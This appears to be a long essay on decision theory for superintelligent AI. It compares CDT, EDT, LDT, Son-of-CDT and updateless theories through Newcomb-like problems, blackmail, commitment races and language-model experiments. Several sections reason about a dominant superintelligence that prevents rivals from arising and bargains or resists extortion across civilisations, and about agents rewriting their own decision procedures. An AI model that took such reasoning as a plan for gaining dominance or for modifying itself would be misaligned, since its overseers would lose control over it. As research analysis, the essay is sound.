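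An agent like this can end up working against itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If the plan holds, the agent gets $999,900. But if the agent unexpectedly gets the chance, after the predictor has gone, to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, it does so and takes both boxes. The opaque box is empty because the predictor foresaw this. The agent ends up with $800, when it would have had $1,000 if it had never hired the assistant.

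Two-boxers rely on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows of a specific alternative that would have left it better off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. CDT appears to violate the principle when it is applied to sequences.

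Defenders of CDT can accept much of this, since they already allow that a disposition to one-box may be worth acquiring. In an example by the philosopher James Joyce, which Arbital quotes, Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and wishes she were the type who refuses it, but still thinks refusing would be a mistake. On this view, a CDT agent that rewires itself is making a good causal choice, though its later acts may be irrational. This is a defense of CDT as a standard of rationality, but it gives a superintelligence no reason to keep using CDT.

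### What it would install instead

The woman in Oesterheld's game could make a separate commitment for every problem she might face. It would be simpler to adopt one general rule, under which she always does what she would have committed to do in that situation when she adopted the rule. Decision theorists use the name Son-of-CDT for the procedure that a CDT agent would adopt in this way.

Two cases from Arbital show its peculiar feature. A CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. The predictor scans the agent's brain at 8 a.m. in one case and at 6 a.m. in the other. At 7 a.m. the agent compares what each possible procedure would cause. Let q be the agent's probability that the 6 a.m. scan led the predictor to put the million in the box, and assume that the predictor never errs.

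| Time of the scan | Install a procedure that takes one box | Install a procedure that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 a.m. | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In the first case, the new procedure causes what the predictor sees, so the agent installs a procedure that takes one box. In the second, the agent can't do anything at 7 a.m. to change a scan made an hour earlier, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. It therefore installs a procedure that takes one box if the scan came after 7 a.m. and both boxes if it came before. The 6 a.m. predictor foresees this modification, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

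The same cut-off applies to copies. The modified agent cooperates with a selfish clone made at 8 a.m. and defects against one made at 6 a.m., even though the earlier clone will have modified itself in the same way at 7 a.m. Son-of-CDT therefore follows LDT for correlations that arise after its creation and CDT for those that arose earlier. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents it builds will keep the original cut-off. A successor written at noon will still treat 7 a.m. as the dividing line, because its maker already cared about scans made since 7 a.m. and had no reason to start caring about earlier ones.

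This description assumes that others respond to what the agent does, not to how it decides. If a CDT agent expected to meet somebody who paid only those who always pick the alphabetically first option, it might install that rule instead. The decision procedure it builds depends on the problems it expects, so "LDT after 7 a.m., CDT before" is the usual answer but doesn't hold in every case.

The cut-off can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein show this with retro blackmail, a variant of their computer-virus extortion. The virus will again do $150 million of damage unless the agent pays $100 million, but the researcher now predicts the agent's response from its original source code. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he has taken the code but before he decides, the agent can modify itself. If he could see from the code that the agent would use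 this chance to commit itself to refusing, he would not release the virus.

A CDT agent makes no such commitment, because it reasons that the researcher's forecast comes from code it can no longer change. If he has concluded that it will refuse, he will not release the virus, whether or not it commits. If he has concluded that it will pay, he will release the virus, and a commitment to refuse would raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. The agent would therefore pay up to r × $50 million to avoid being given the commitment, where r is the probability it assigns to his expecting payment. It cannot avoid this problem by modifying itself earlier, because its original code exists before its first decision.

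### Why the change does not reach distant agents

When a CDT agent modifies itself into son-of-CDT, the change cannot affect distant civilisations, and neither could any other commitment the agent might make. Son-of-CDT therefore treats their choices as fixed, as CDT does, and does not cooperate with them. This would be true even if the agent rewrote itself in the first second of its existence.

Oesterheld allows an exception under the many-worlds interpretation for the agent's own future branches, but it is limited. A CDT agent would want the near-copies in those branches to cooperate with one another, but they would usually inherit its goals, and agents with the same goals have much less to trade than strangers do. The exception also excludes alien civilisations in other branches, because they do not descend from the agent.

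Doubt about decision theory could lead a CDT agent to help distant agents. Suppose it is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and that helping loses it 1 unit but, if EDT is right, is worth 1,000 units in return. Helping then has an expected benefit of 10 units, against a loss of 1. Oesterheld mentions an argument of Treutlein's that in a large enough universe, theories such as EDT will dominate any calculation of this kind. The calculation requires the agent to measure the stakes under each theory on a common scale and to have doubts about CDT, which a machine that simply runs CDT would not have.

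### Cohen and Yudkowsky on whether CDT is enough

In 2018, Michael Cohen and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Facebook about whether these limits matter. Cohen was more than 99% confident that an aligned superintelligence (one with the goals its makers intended) would secure humanity's future if it used CDT. He accepted that it would soon stop using CDT, but he trusted whatever it chose to hand power to. If he was right, researchers could spend less time on decision theory and more on problems like getting a machine's goals to refer to the right things in the world.

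Yudkowsky thought that CDT could be good enough for a first machine with a limited task, as long as it thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. He argued that without those restrictions, an LDT agent could take nearly everything from the machine. His example was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses.

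A CDT responder accepts one cent because a cent is more than nothing and refusing cannot change an offer already made. A CDT proposer offers $9.99 and keeps one cent if it knows the responder will refuse anything less. So if a CDT opponent can predict an LDT agent's choices, the LDT agent will refuse anything below $9.99 as responder and offer one cent as proposer, which gets it $9.99 in either role.

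Cohen asked why a CDT agent with no rivals yet could not follow this reasoning and replace itself with something unexploitable before an adversary arrived. Yudkowsky answered that it would see no point. The CDT agent predicts that the LDT agent will refuse offers below $9.99 from any successor it builds. The LDT agent chose that policy by working out what the CDT agent would build, but the CDT agent does not think it can influence this. It therefore treats the refusal as a fixed fact about its environment and builds a successor that offers $9.99, so the successor is exploitable too.

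Cohen doubted that "whatever it builds" could be made precise. The phrase could not mean every agent created after a CDT agent has existed, because some human has already followed CDT, so it would cover everyone since. If the LDT agent treated even one possible kind of successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. If the LDT agent treated no kind fairly, it would have to treat all later agents unfairly. He asked whether an LDT machine would get only a cent if its human designer had an ancestor who followed CDT.

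Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT. Cohen was not persuaded, because he thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expected to meet.

Christopher Leong asked for a paper showing how LDT agents could carry out the exploit, and Yudkowsky referred him to general material on LDT. Linda Linsefors pointed out that the LDT agent needs to know its opponent's history. A successor might not be exploitable if it could pass for an agent that had always followed LDT, or leave its origin in doubt.

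Cohen also argued, independently of these points, that the first unbounded superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage and make sure nobody ever built anything able to challenge it. He admitted that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this argument. But he thought that once people knew how to build such a machine, giving it a different decision theory would bring no further gains.

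Yudkowsky had a separate reason for studying LDT even if the first machine used CDT, because designers would need to understand the better theory to know which thoughts to keep the machine away from. He would likewise have more trust in programmers who chose a simple sorting method if they also understood the complicated one.

### What does the rival's demand depend on?

Cohen and Yudkowsky seem to have had different rivals in mind. Suppose a rival arrives and reads the successor's code before deciding what to demand. A CDT parent can affect that decision by writing a successor that refuses unfair offers, so it will, and Cohen is right that it can protect itself in time. If the rival instead settled its demand long before, by reasoning about what CDT agents build, the parent sees nothing to gain from a stubborn successor. Yudkowsky's argument then holds, and the rival only needs to predict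 correctly that this successor will give in, which doesn't require a general definition of "descendant".

To illustrate Linsefors's point with numbers, suppose the rival thinks the agent will give in to a demand for $9.99 with probability y, and that the rival could get $5 for certain by asking for half. The extreme demand has an expected value of $9.99y, so the rival should make it only if y exceeds about 50.05%. The agent can therefore deter the demand by keeping y below that threshold, without having to prove that it was never a CDT agent.

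### Exploitation and missed gains

An agent can lose to an LDT agent by being exploited or by forgoing gains. It is exploited if others single it out and leave it worse off than if they had never appeared, as when it pays the blackmailer $100 million. It forgoes gains if it ends up no worse off than it would have been alone but misses something it could have had, as when it defects against a twin and gets 1 instead of 2. Accepting a cent out of $10 that neither player had before is also a missed gain, although Yudkowsky described his argument as showing that an LDT agent could take all of a CDT agent's marbles.

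Moving away from CDT can also make exploitation easier. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the program perfectly. He sends it a message only if either the scandal will happen or the program will pay him $100 million on receiving the message, but not both. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

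An EDT program that receives the message reasons that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses. Losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so it pays. Since scandals are rare, it gets the message 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or about $100.2 million. A CDT program ignores the message because paying cannot prevent a scandal, and its expected loss is only $600,000. LDT agents also refuse.

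For a dominant agent, the balance between these dangers depends on who else exists. If it is alone, no one can blackmail it or make it an offer, and Cohen's conclusion holds. Only its own copies can then give rise to Newcomb-like decisions. Son-of-CDT handles decisions involving copies made after the modification, and a CDT agent that intends to spread across a galaxy can modify itself first. It will not honour any bargain that its makers based on a forecast from its original code, but by then it loses nothing by refusing.

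A rival that arrives later from outside the region is more dangerous. Participants in an older forum discussion imagined an alien superintelligence that commits to fighting any AI descended from a CDT agent, even if both would be destroyed, unless it receives 99% of that AI's resources. Son-of-CDT, the agent that a CDT agent modifies itself into, gives in whenever fighting would leave it with less than 1%, provided the alien chose its policy independently of anything the agent did after the modification. It resists if the alien forms its policy by observing the modified agent.

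An alien might learn the agent's original code without ever having visited, by working out the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe, then simulating history up to the moment when somebody built the agent. However, quantum events may be truly random, in which case the simulation would produce many possible histories. Simulating the whole universe also would not tell the alien which part of it the agent comes from. Even so, the alien might learn enough to predict that machines built in a certain way will give in.

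An agent's strength also limits how much it would give up under threat. If it expects to keep 40% of its resources in a war, it will not hand over more than 60% to avoid one, whatever decision theory it follows. Cohen's dominant machine would have had a long time to prepare. It could prevent anyone in its region from building a rival, but a rival could still arise elsewhere and travel towards it.

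Agents that the dominant agent can reach only acausally cannot take anything from its region, but they could still try to threaten it, for example by planning to destroy things it values in their own regions unless it serves their goals. A CDT agent would ignore such a threat because nothing it does can causally stop them, and agents that predict this have no reason to carry the threat out. CDT thus protects the dominant agent from exploitation, but the agent also forgoes any benefit from cooperating with distant agents. Cohen's claim that a better decision theory would bring no further gains is right only if that cooperation is worth little or nothing.

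### Commitment races

LDT does not settle every contest either. If both players in an ultimatum game are LDT agents, each would like its terms to be as fixed as if they were painted on a rock. In Arbital's example, one rock reads "Offer $1" and the other reads "Reject all under $9". Whoever commits first can expect the other to adapt, so both have a reason to commit early, before they have learned or thought much. Theorists call this a commitment race. If the players commit to incompatible terms, neither gets anything.

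Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, has pointed out that careful thought can be a disadvantage in such a race. Suppose A plans to simulate B until it sees what B will demand, and then choose its best reply. B can predict that A will learn of any commitment B makes before making one of its own, so B commits to accepting only a deal that favours B. A sees this commitment in its simulation and gives in. If A had stopped the simulation earlier and committed to an equal split, B might have predicted that and agreed.

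Dai worries more that a superintelligence would make a subtle mistake of this kind than that it would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT. A dominant agent would find the mistake hard to avoid, because it has enough computing power to simulate others for a very long time and would naturally want to study any rival before meeting it. An updateless agent could in principle look at B's commitment and refuse it anyway, but if B does the same, they return to the case of two rocks.

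Arbital describes a possible way out, though nobody has derived it from first principles. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer q with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

An agent that considers an even split of $10 fair accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ by a cent still reach a deal 99.8% of the time. Neither has to commit first, because neither gains by trying to take more than the other considers fair.

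The same idea could deter threats. Suppose that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and either player can also start a nuclear war that gives each of them −100. One player threatens war unless the other lets him defect. If she gives in 98.8% of the time and starts the war herself the other 1.2%, he can expect 0.988 × 3 − 0.012 × 100 = 1.76, which is less than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation. The method breaks down if the players disagree widely about what is fair. It is also weaker if the threatener often meets others who always give in, because he may accept an occasional disaster in exchange for what he gains from them.

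### When the theories give the same answer

In many situations, it makes no difference which theory an agent follows. Arbital notes that a CDT agent does as well as any other if its results depend only on what it physically does, not on predictions of it. LDT agents usually do equally well, but not always. For example, suppose a $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days earlier, Omega predicted whether LDT would recommend picking it up, and would have blown up an orphanage if the answer was yes. Omega ignores what other theories recommend. The LDT agent therefore leaves the bill, while the CDT agent picks it up and nothing bad happens.

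A more formal condition models the world as a program that calls the agent at various points, each time giving it some information and getting back a decision. CDT and updateless theories agree if the agent never receives the same information twice and always receives information in the same order. Most planning meets this condition, because last year's decision comes before this year's and neither is repeated. Newcomb's problem fails it if the predictor simulates the agent, because the simulated agent and the real one both see two boxes and face the same decision.

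An agent that repeatedly copies itself will often be unable to tell which copy it is. A CDT agent's choice then depends on how it assigns probabilities. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers a coin toss that creates one copy of an agent if it lands heads and two copies, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. On one view, each copy should still give tails a probability of 1/2. On another, each should reason as though it were picked at random from everyone who might exist, which makes the probability of tails 2/3.

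Suppose every copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and all the copies want to maximise their total winnings. The most each should pay is as follows.

| | Tails has probability 1/2 | Tails has probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| EDT | 67 cents | 80 cents |

An EDT copy expects its twin to buy whenever it does, so it counts the winnings on tails twice. A CDT copy counts only its own ticket, but it can reach the same decision by giving tails a higher probability. Armstrong observes that EDT with the first way of assigning probabilities generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with the second. An updateless agent choosing a policy before the toss would also pay up to 67 cents. A CDT agent with shared goals and suitable beliefs about which copy it is can therefore act like an updateless one without changing its decision theory.

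It may even take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld notes that CDT can recommend this if the agent might itself be the simulation that the predictor uses to decide whether to fill the box, and if it would still care about the money that the real agent receives. Let s be the probability that it is the simulation. In that case, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1 million. If the agent is real, taking both boxes gains it $1,000. It should take one box when

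s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is true whenever s is above about 0.1%. With one simulation and one real agent, s might be 50%. The argument fails if the agent cares only about money that it will receive itself, because a simulated agent receives none. It also fails if the predictor relies on a proof or a brain scan and never runs anything that the agent could mistake for itself.

As with simulated tests that reward mercy, uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation gives a dominant CDT agent a possible causal reason to cooperate with agents beyond its light cone, provided that it cares about its goals being achieved anywhere. If some of those agents simulate it to decide whether to help it, it may be inside one of those simulations, where cooperating would cause them to help. The same uncertainty would remove its immunity to distant threats, because an agent that may be running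 on the threatener's computer can no longer assume that giving in would have no effect.

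## Would superintelligent agents converge on one decision theory?

A CDT agent that rewrites itself still ignores predictions made before the rewrite, while an EDT agent has no such cut-off. So the decision theory an agent starts with may affect the one it ends up with, however intelligent it becomes. How much superintelligences would still agree depends on what they are supposed to agree about.

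### Choices, copies, theories and priors

Agents could converge on their choices in ordinary problems, their treatment of their future copies, their decision theory, or their prior (the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence). Two agents can agree on any one of these and still disagree on the next.

An agent's choices in ordinary problems reveal very little about which decision theory it follows, because the theories rarely differ there. Two superintelligences could build identical power stations for a billion years while one followed CDT and the other LDT. Even a Newcomb-like choice may not distinguish the theories. EDT and LDT agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but only the EDT agent pays a researcher whose message says that either a scandal is coming or the agent will pay him.

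Agents that treat their future copies the same way can also differ about the past. Suppose one agent starts with CDT and another with EDT, and both rewrite themselves at 7 a.m. A third has been updateless since before it had any evidence. All three face Omega, a perfect predictor, in Newcomb's problem and in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails.

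| Problem | Started with CDT | Started with EDT | Always updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, brain scan at 8 a.m. | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, brain scan at 6 a.m. | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, scan and coin toss at 8 a.m. | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, agent saw tails at 6 a.m. | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Someone who tested these agents only on scans and tosses after 7 a.m. would conclude that all three followed one theory. The first two respond differently to the 6 a.m. scan, because the EDT agent treats its decision to install a one-boxing procedure as evidence of what the scan showed. Both differ from the third agent in their response to the coin toss, because they see no benefit in paying once they know that the coin landed tails.

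Two agents that have always been updateless can still act differently if their priors differ. Let h be the prior probability of heads. The policy of paying Omega is worth $10,000h − $100(1 − h), which is positive when h is above about 1%. An agent whose prior for heads was 5% pays, and one whose prior was 0.5% refuses. Both have seen the coin land tails and are certain of it. That would end the disagreement if they updated, but updateless agents still act on their priors.

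### Is a decision theory more like a value or a belief?

In a recent forum debate, one commenter argued that decision theories are more like values than empirical beliefs, so there is no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent beings to share one. As an example, the commenter said that CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves into different things. Another participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence wouldn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves.

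The two were closer than they first appeared. Both accepted that a CDT agent would make itself cooperate with its later copies but not with twins outside its light cone. They still disagreed about how much this exception matters. It might be a minor oddity for an agent surrounded by rivals and copies, but a dominant agent's only equals are outside its light cone, where the exception applies.

The second participant compared decision theories to the priors that people bring to evidence. Priors do not all converge either, since no evidence will persuade someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, but they converge within broad classes. Decision theories might also fall into classes, and the participant guessed that all actual minds would end up in the same one, but said that nobody had studied the question.

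The same participant also doubted that values are simply chosen, since a mind starts with only a rough, partial idea of what it wants and must reason a good deal, partly about decisions, before it has anything like a complete ranking of outcomes. If so, agents that came to reason alike might also want somewhat similar things, and calling something "like a value" would not imply that it is arbitrary.

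Yudkowsky holds that decision theory has several fixed points, meaning theories that an agent would keep after examining them. An agent that starts with CDT moves to Son-of-CDT and stays there instead of adopting functional decision theory. He concludes, as he does for goals, that an agent can become much more competent without acquiring the parts of a decision theory that its designers would have wanted.

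A fixed point is possible because an agent judges a proposed replacement by the theory it already has. In the 6 a.m. scan case, a CDT agent calculates that a one-boxing procedure is worth $1,000 less than a two-boxing one, while an EDT agent calculates that it is worth $999,000 more. The two agents agree about how the predictor works and how rich one-boxers and two-boxers usually become, so more data about predictors would not change either calculation.

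The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is any well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. People can still argue for one, but on this view they are not disagreeing about a fact. Intelligent agents therefore couldn't converge by all discovering the right theory, as they might all discover a theorem, though they might still end up alike because they had survived similar competition. Even if there is a correct theory, some agents might never adopt it, because doing so would be a mistake by the standards of the theory they start with.

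### How far does the comparison with priors go?

Convergence of beliefs has mathematical support. *Deceptive Credences*, by Gong, Kadane and colleagues, describes a familiar defence of subjective probability, which is that people who share more and more evidence will almost surely approach certainty about the truth if none of them starts with an extreme opinion. For example, if one agent begins 90% confident of a hypothesis and another 10% confident, evidence that is a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false will make both more than 99.999% confident. However, the result depends on technical conditions, and the paper examines ways in which it fails, including cases where an agent becomes certain of something false.

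Sometimes the evidence cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. In an example from the philosopher Gordon Belot, a coin is biased two-thirds towards either heads or tails, and it may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. An observer who learns only the results of the tosses can discover the bias but not the denomination. If one observer starts 80% confident that it is a nickel and another starts 10% confident, and neither thinks the denomination affects the bias, they will still be 80% and 10% confident after a million tosses.

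A dominant agent cannot observe what distant agents did, so its beliefs about its correlation with them are like beliefs about the denomination. Superintelligences could therefore disagree about such correlations forever.

The choice between CDT and EDT is even less like an ordinary disagreement about evidence. An observer who believes that the coin is a nickel could be shown the coin. But CDT and EDT agents can make identical predictions about everything that will happen and differ only about which probabilities should guide a choice, so theorems about the convergence of beliefs do not apply to their disagreement. The comparison with priors shows that a subject can have a lot of structure without complete convergence, but it gives no reason to expect only one class of decision theories to survive.

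### What updateless theories leave open

Even agents that all try to improve on LDT might not settle on the same theory. Wei Dai says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he is unsure whether updateless decision theory is on the right track. He lists seven problems and knows of no definitive solution to any of them.

One problem concerns values that refer to the agent itself, which philosophers call indexical. Suppose somebody will copy a selfish agent tonight. Tomorrow, the first copy can press a button that gives it $2 and takes $3 from the second. Tonight the agent is equally likely to end up as either copy, so it would lose 50 cents on average if the first copy pressed the button, and it wants that copy not to press. Tomorrow the first copy will know which one it is and will want to press. An agent with such values therefore has a reason to get rid of them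 before it is copied. Updateless theories avoid the conflict by assigning values to whole histories of the world, in which nobody is marked as "me". But humans seem to care about themselves in particular, and these theories leave open what should become of that concern.

Updateless theories also turn some questions about probability into questions about preference. In Armstrong's coin toss, where tails creates a second copy, an updateless agent pays up to 67 cents for the ticket if it wants to maximize its copies' total winnings, but only up to 50 cents if it wants to maximize their average. On the updateless view, there is no further question of how likely tails is from a copy's point of view. Wei Dai asks whether that is right, and where the preference for totals or averages would come from.

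Another problem is how an agent should treat what it learns by thinking. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even. An agent that has calculated the digit and found it odd knows that the other outcome was never possible. To justify paying, it must act on a policy from before the calculation. But it is unclear what other mathematical knowledge it should set aside, and if it sets aside too much, it can no longer work out the consequences of any policy. Wei Dai adds that commitment races continue in "logical time", where the agent that has worked out less counts as earlier.

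A further problem is that CDT agents can do better than LDT agents when they live among them. Suppose strangers meet in pairs to play Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). Nobody can tell who follows which theory. If a share c of them follow CDT and defect, and the LDT agents all cooperate, then on average

an LDT agent gets 2(1 − c)

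a CDT agent gets 3(1 − c) + c = 3 − 2c.

The CDT agent always gets 1 more. The LDT agents should still cooperate if c is below one half, because they would each get only 1 if they all defected.

Competition could therefore favour CDT. If agents leave descendants in proportion to their winnings, a CDT minority grows from 10% to 59% of the population in five generations. At that point the LDT agents do better to defect too, everyone gets a payoff of 1, and the shares stop changing. The opposite happens on Oesterheld's planet of near-copies, because cooperators there mostly meet other cooperators. Which theory selection favours therefore depends on which agents meet and what they can find out about each other, and more than one theory may survive.

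Wei Dai's remaining problems are about reasoning with linked choices in general. Game theory becomes more confusing when players cannot treat each other's choices as independent. Nobody has settled how an agent should reason about what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Updateless theories also assume that the agent can read its own source code, which humans cannot do. A superintelligence probably could, but it would still lack the code of distant agents, which it would also need to work out exactly how its choices are connected to theirs.

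There is therefore not yet a definite "refined" decision theory for agents to converge on. Two superintelligences could each improve LDT carefully, answer these questions differently, and then pay different prices for Armstrong's ticket or disagree about the digit of π.

### What would make a dominant agent revise its theory?

An agent with rivals loses resources if its decision theory is poor, and it may notice why. A dominant agent would have little experience of that kind. It could learn from its own copies, since copies running two distant stations will eventually discover their mistake if they keep building the worse of two projects. But a CDT agent can correct this by giving the copies better instructions, without changing its mind about agents it cannot affect.

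Agents could also converge through deliberate research, but each would use its current decision theory to decide whether to do it. Suppose a study would take 1 unit of resources and has a 10% chance of finding a form of distant cooperation that an EDT agent would value at 1,000 units. An EDT agent expects to gain 99 units from the study, while a CDT agent expects to lose 1 because it gives no value to cooperation that it cannot cause. The CDT agent therefore has the least reason to investigate, even though it would have to change the most. It might still study other theories to predict agents that use them, but it could understand those theories without adopting them.

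Dominance also gives an agent time to examine its decision theory. Wei Dai thinks it would be dangerous for an agent to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy before it has found the flaws in that theory. Agents in a race would risk being overtaken if they waited, but a dominant agent would not. Some galaxies would move out of its reach as the universe expands, but it could secure those first and decide later what to do with them.

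Wei Dai thinks the first self-improving AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. He distinguishes this from reasoning within the AI's current decision theory, which would tend to lead a CDT agent to Son-of-CDT. He worries that the AI might do the philosophy badly and make subtle mistakes, such as the one that puts a careful thinker at a disadvantage in a commitment race.

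In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to any plan in which a machine answers a philosophical question that its designers cannot answer. He argued that philosophical problems are hard mainly because nobody knows which procedure would produce the right answer, and that anyone who did know could probably find the answer without much computing. Wei Dai has argued for the opposite view. The two disagree about whether people could recognise a good method of doing philosophy without already having its results. If people could, agents built to use that method might converge from different starting points. Otherwise, each agent's answer would depend on which method its makers had mistaken for a good one.

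The commenter who likened decision theories to values suggested that designers could treat the two the same way. They could build AI systems that avoid acts that make sense only under a theory humans might reject on reflection, and that help humans work out what they endorse. The commenter had no opinion on whether this would be easier for decision theories than for values. If this approach succeeded, a dominant agent's decision theory would depend on what its makers came to endorse, and other civilisations might endorse something else.

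### What trial and error teaches

Researchers can observe what simpler agents learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that learn from rewards. Such a program estimates the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the program takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. On average, one box then contains 10p, and taking both boxes brings 10p + 5. The program's average reward is

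p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The program would do best by always taking one box, which gives an average of 10. But whatever p is, it gets 5 more when it takes both, so its estimates push it towards two-boxing, which gives only 5.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a program keeps exploring and eventually settles on a policy, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every act it includes is the best one available to an agent known to have that policy. In this Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing qualifies. The result seems to favour CDT, but it depends on what the predictor forecasts and what the program evaluates. If the predictor forecasts the act itself and the program cannot randomise in secret, the problem becomes an ordinary one, in which the program can see that one-boxing earns more and learn to do it. Earlier studies cited by Bell and colleagues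 found that learners usually reach the evidential optimum if they assign values to whole policies instead of to acts.

Identical programs can also learn different policies. Suppose a program plays against an opponent who uses the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable. A program that has settled on B gets nothing instead of 1 if it tries A while its opponent still chooses B.

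Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find her. Her only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that always favours one act, apart from occasional experiments, cannot follow that policy, so it keeps switching which city it favours. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to choose one city two-thirds of the time, programs reliably found that policy if they became less random slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, the programs seemed to cycle indefinitely, though Bell and colleagues could not prove it.

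These learners are very simple, and most of the results concern a single repeated situation. A superintelligence could reason about a predictor before meeting one. It would also get no reward signal from distant agents, so trial and error could not teach it to start or stop cooperating with them.

### What philosophers and language models choose

Philosophers have had longer than anyone else to converge on a decision theory, and they have not. Among those who chose either one box or two for Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of the profession, two picked at random would agree about 51% of the time, barely more than chance. The survey is weak evidence about superintelligences, because the disagreement may mean only that the problem is too hard for humans, or that people stop arguing once they have found a position they can defend. It also asked about choices rather than theories,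 and two philosophers who both take one box may have quite different theories.

Language models seem to be moving towards EDT. In 2024, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some are about what CDT or EDT would recommend and have undisputed answers, while others are about what the model itself would do. Models that understood the theories better tended to choose as EDT recommends. In later tests of models from many developers, the correlation between understanding and favouring EDT was about 0.8. It was 0.97 for Anthropic's models and 0.55 for OpenAI's.

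This may not mean that intelligence leads to EDT. Among Anthropic's main models, the preference correlates as closely with release date as with general ability, so another change in training over those years could be responsible. Forum commenters have suggested that newer models read more text from communities that favour one-boxing, that other companies train their models on Anthropic's, or that training models alongside one another encourages cooperation. The researchers tested one alternative, that all models lean towards EDT equally and the better ones apply it more accurately. A model's general ability still predicted its choice after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario.

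Answers to the questions are also weak evidence of which theory a model follows. Cooper examined 17 questions on which one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer on 13 of them, and only two of the 17 clearly distinguish ordinary EDT from updateless theories. One of the 13 resembles the chewing-gum problem. Both theories recommend chewing if EDT includes the tickle defence, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining.

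Cooper had set aside other questions because they test more than one thing. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new program will learn to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. The model answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejected CDT could easily give it too. Models' answers can also depend on the wording. One tester reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

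Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between CDT and LDT agents above. They told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

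| Models | Response to greater similarity |
|---|---|
| Six of the nine | Cooperation rises from never to always, becoming complete at 60% to 80% similarity |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and never at the highest levels |
| GPT-4o | Chooses unpredictably, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

For comparison, Kundu and colleagues calculate that an evidential reasoner should cooperate above 50% similarity, if "similarity" means the probability that the other player's choice would change along with the reasoner's. This threshold is equivalent to the 75% chance of matching in Soares and Fallenstein's version. When the researchers added 3 to each player's payoff when the other cooperates, the threshold fell to 20%. Three of the five models they retested then cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached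 a level between 10% and 30%, depending on the model. Many of the models' written explanations used superrational reasoning, and few mentioned the common good.

But most of the models did not take into account what the number meant. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the similarity number came from die rolls or coin tosses. Only two of the five models tested mostly recognised this as noise, and even those sometimes cooperated when the number reached 100%. The models also judged one another to be very similar after reading one another's explanations, even on a test where their answers often differed.

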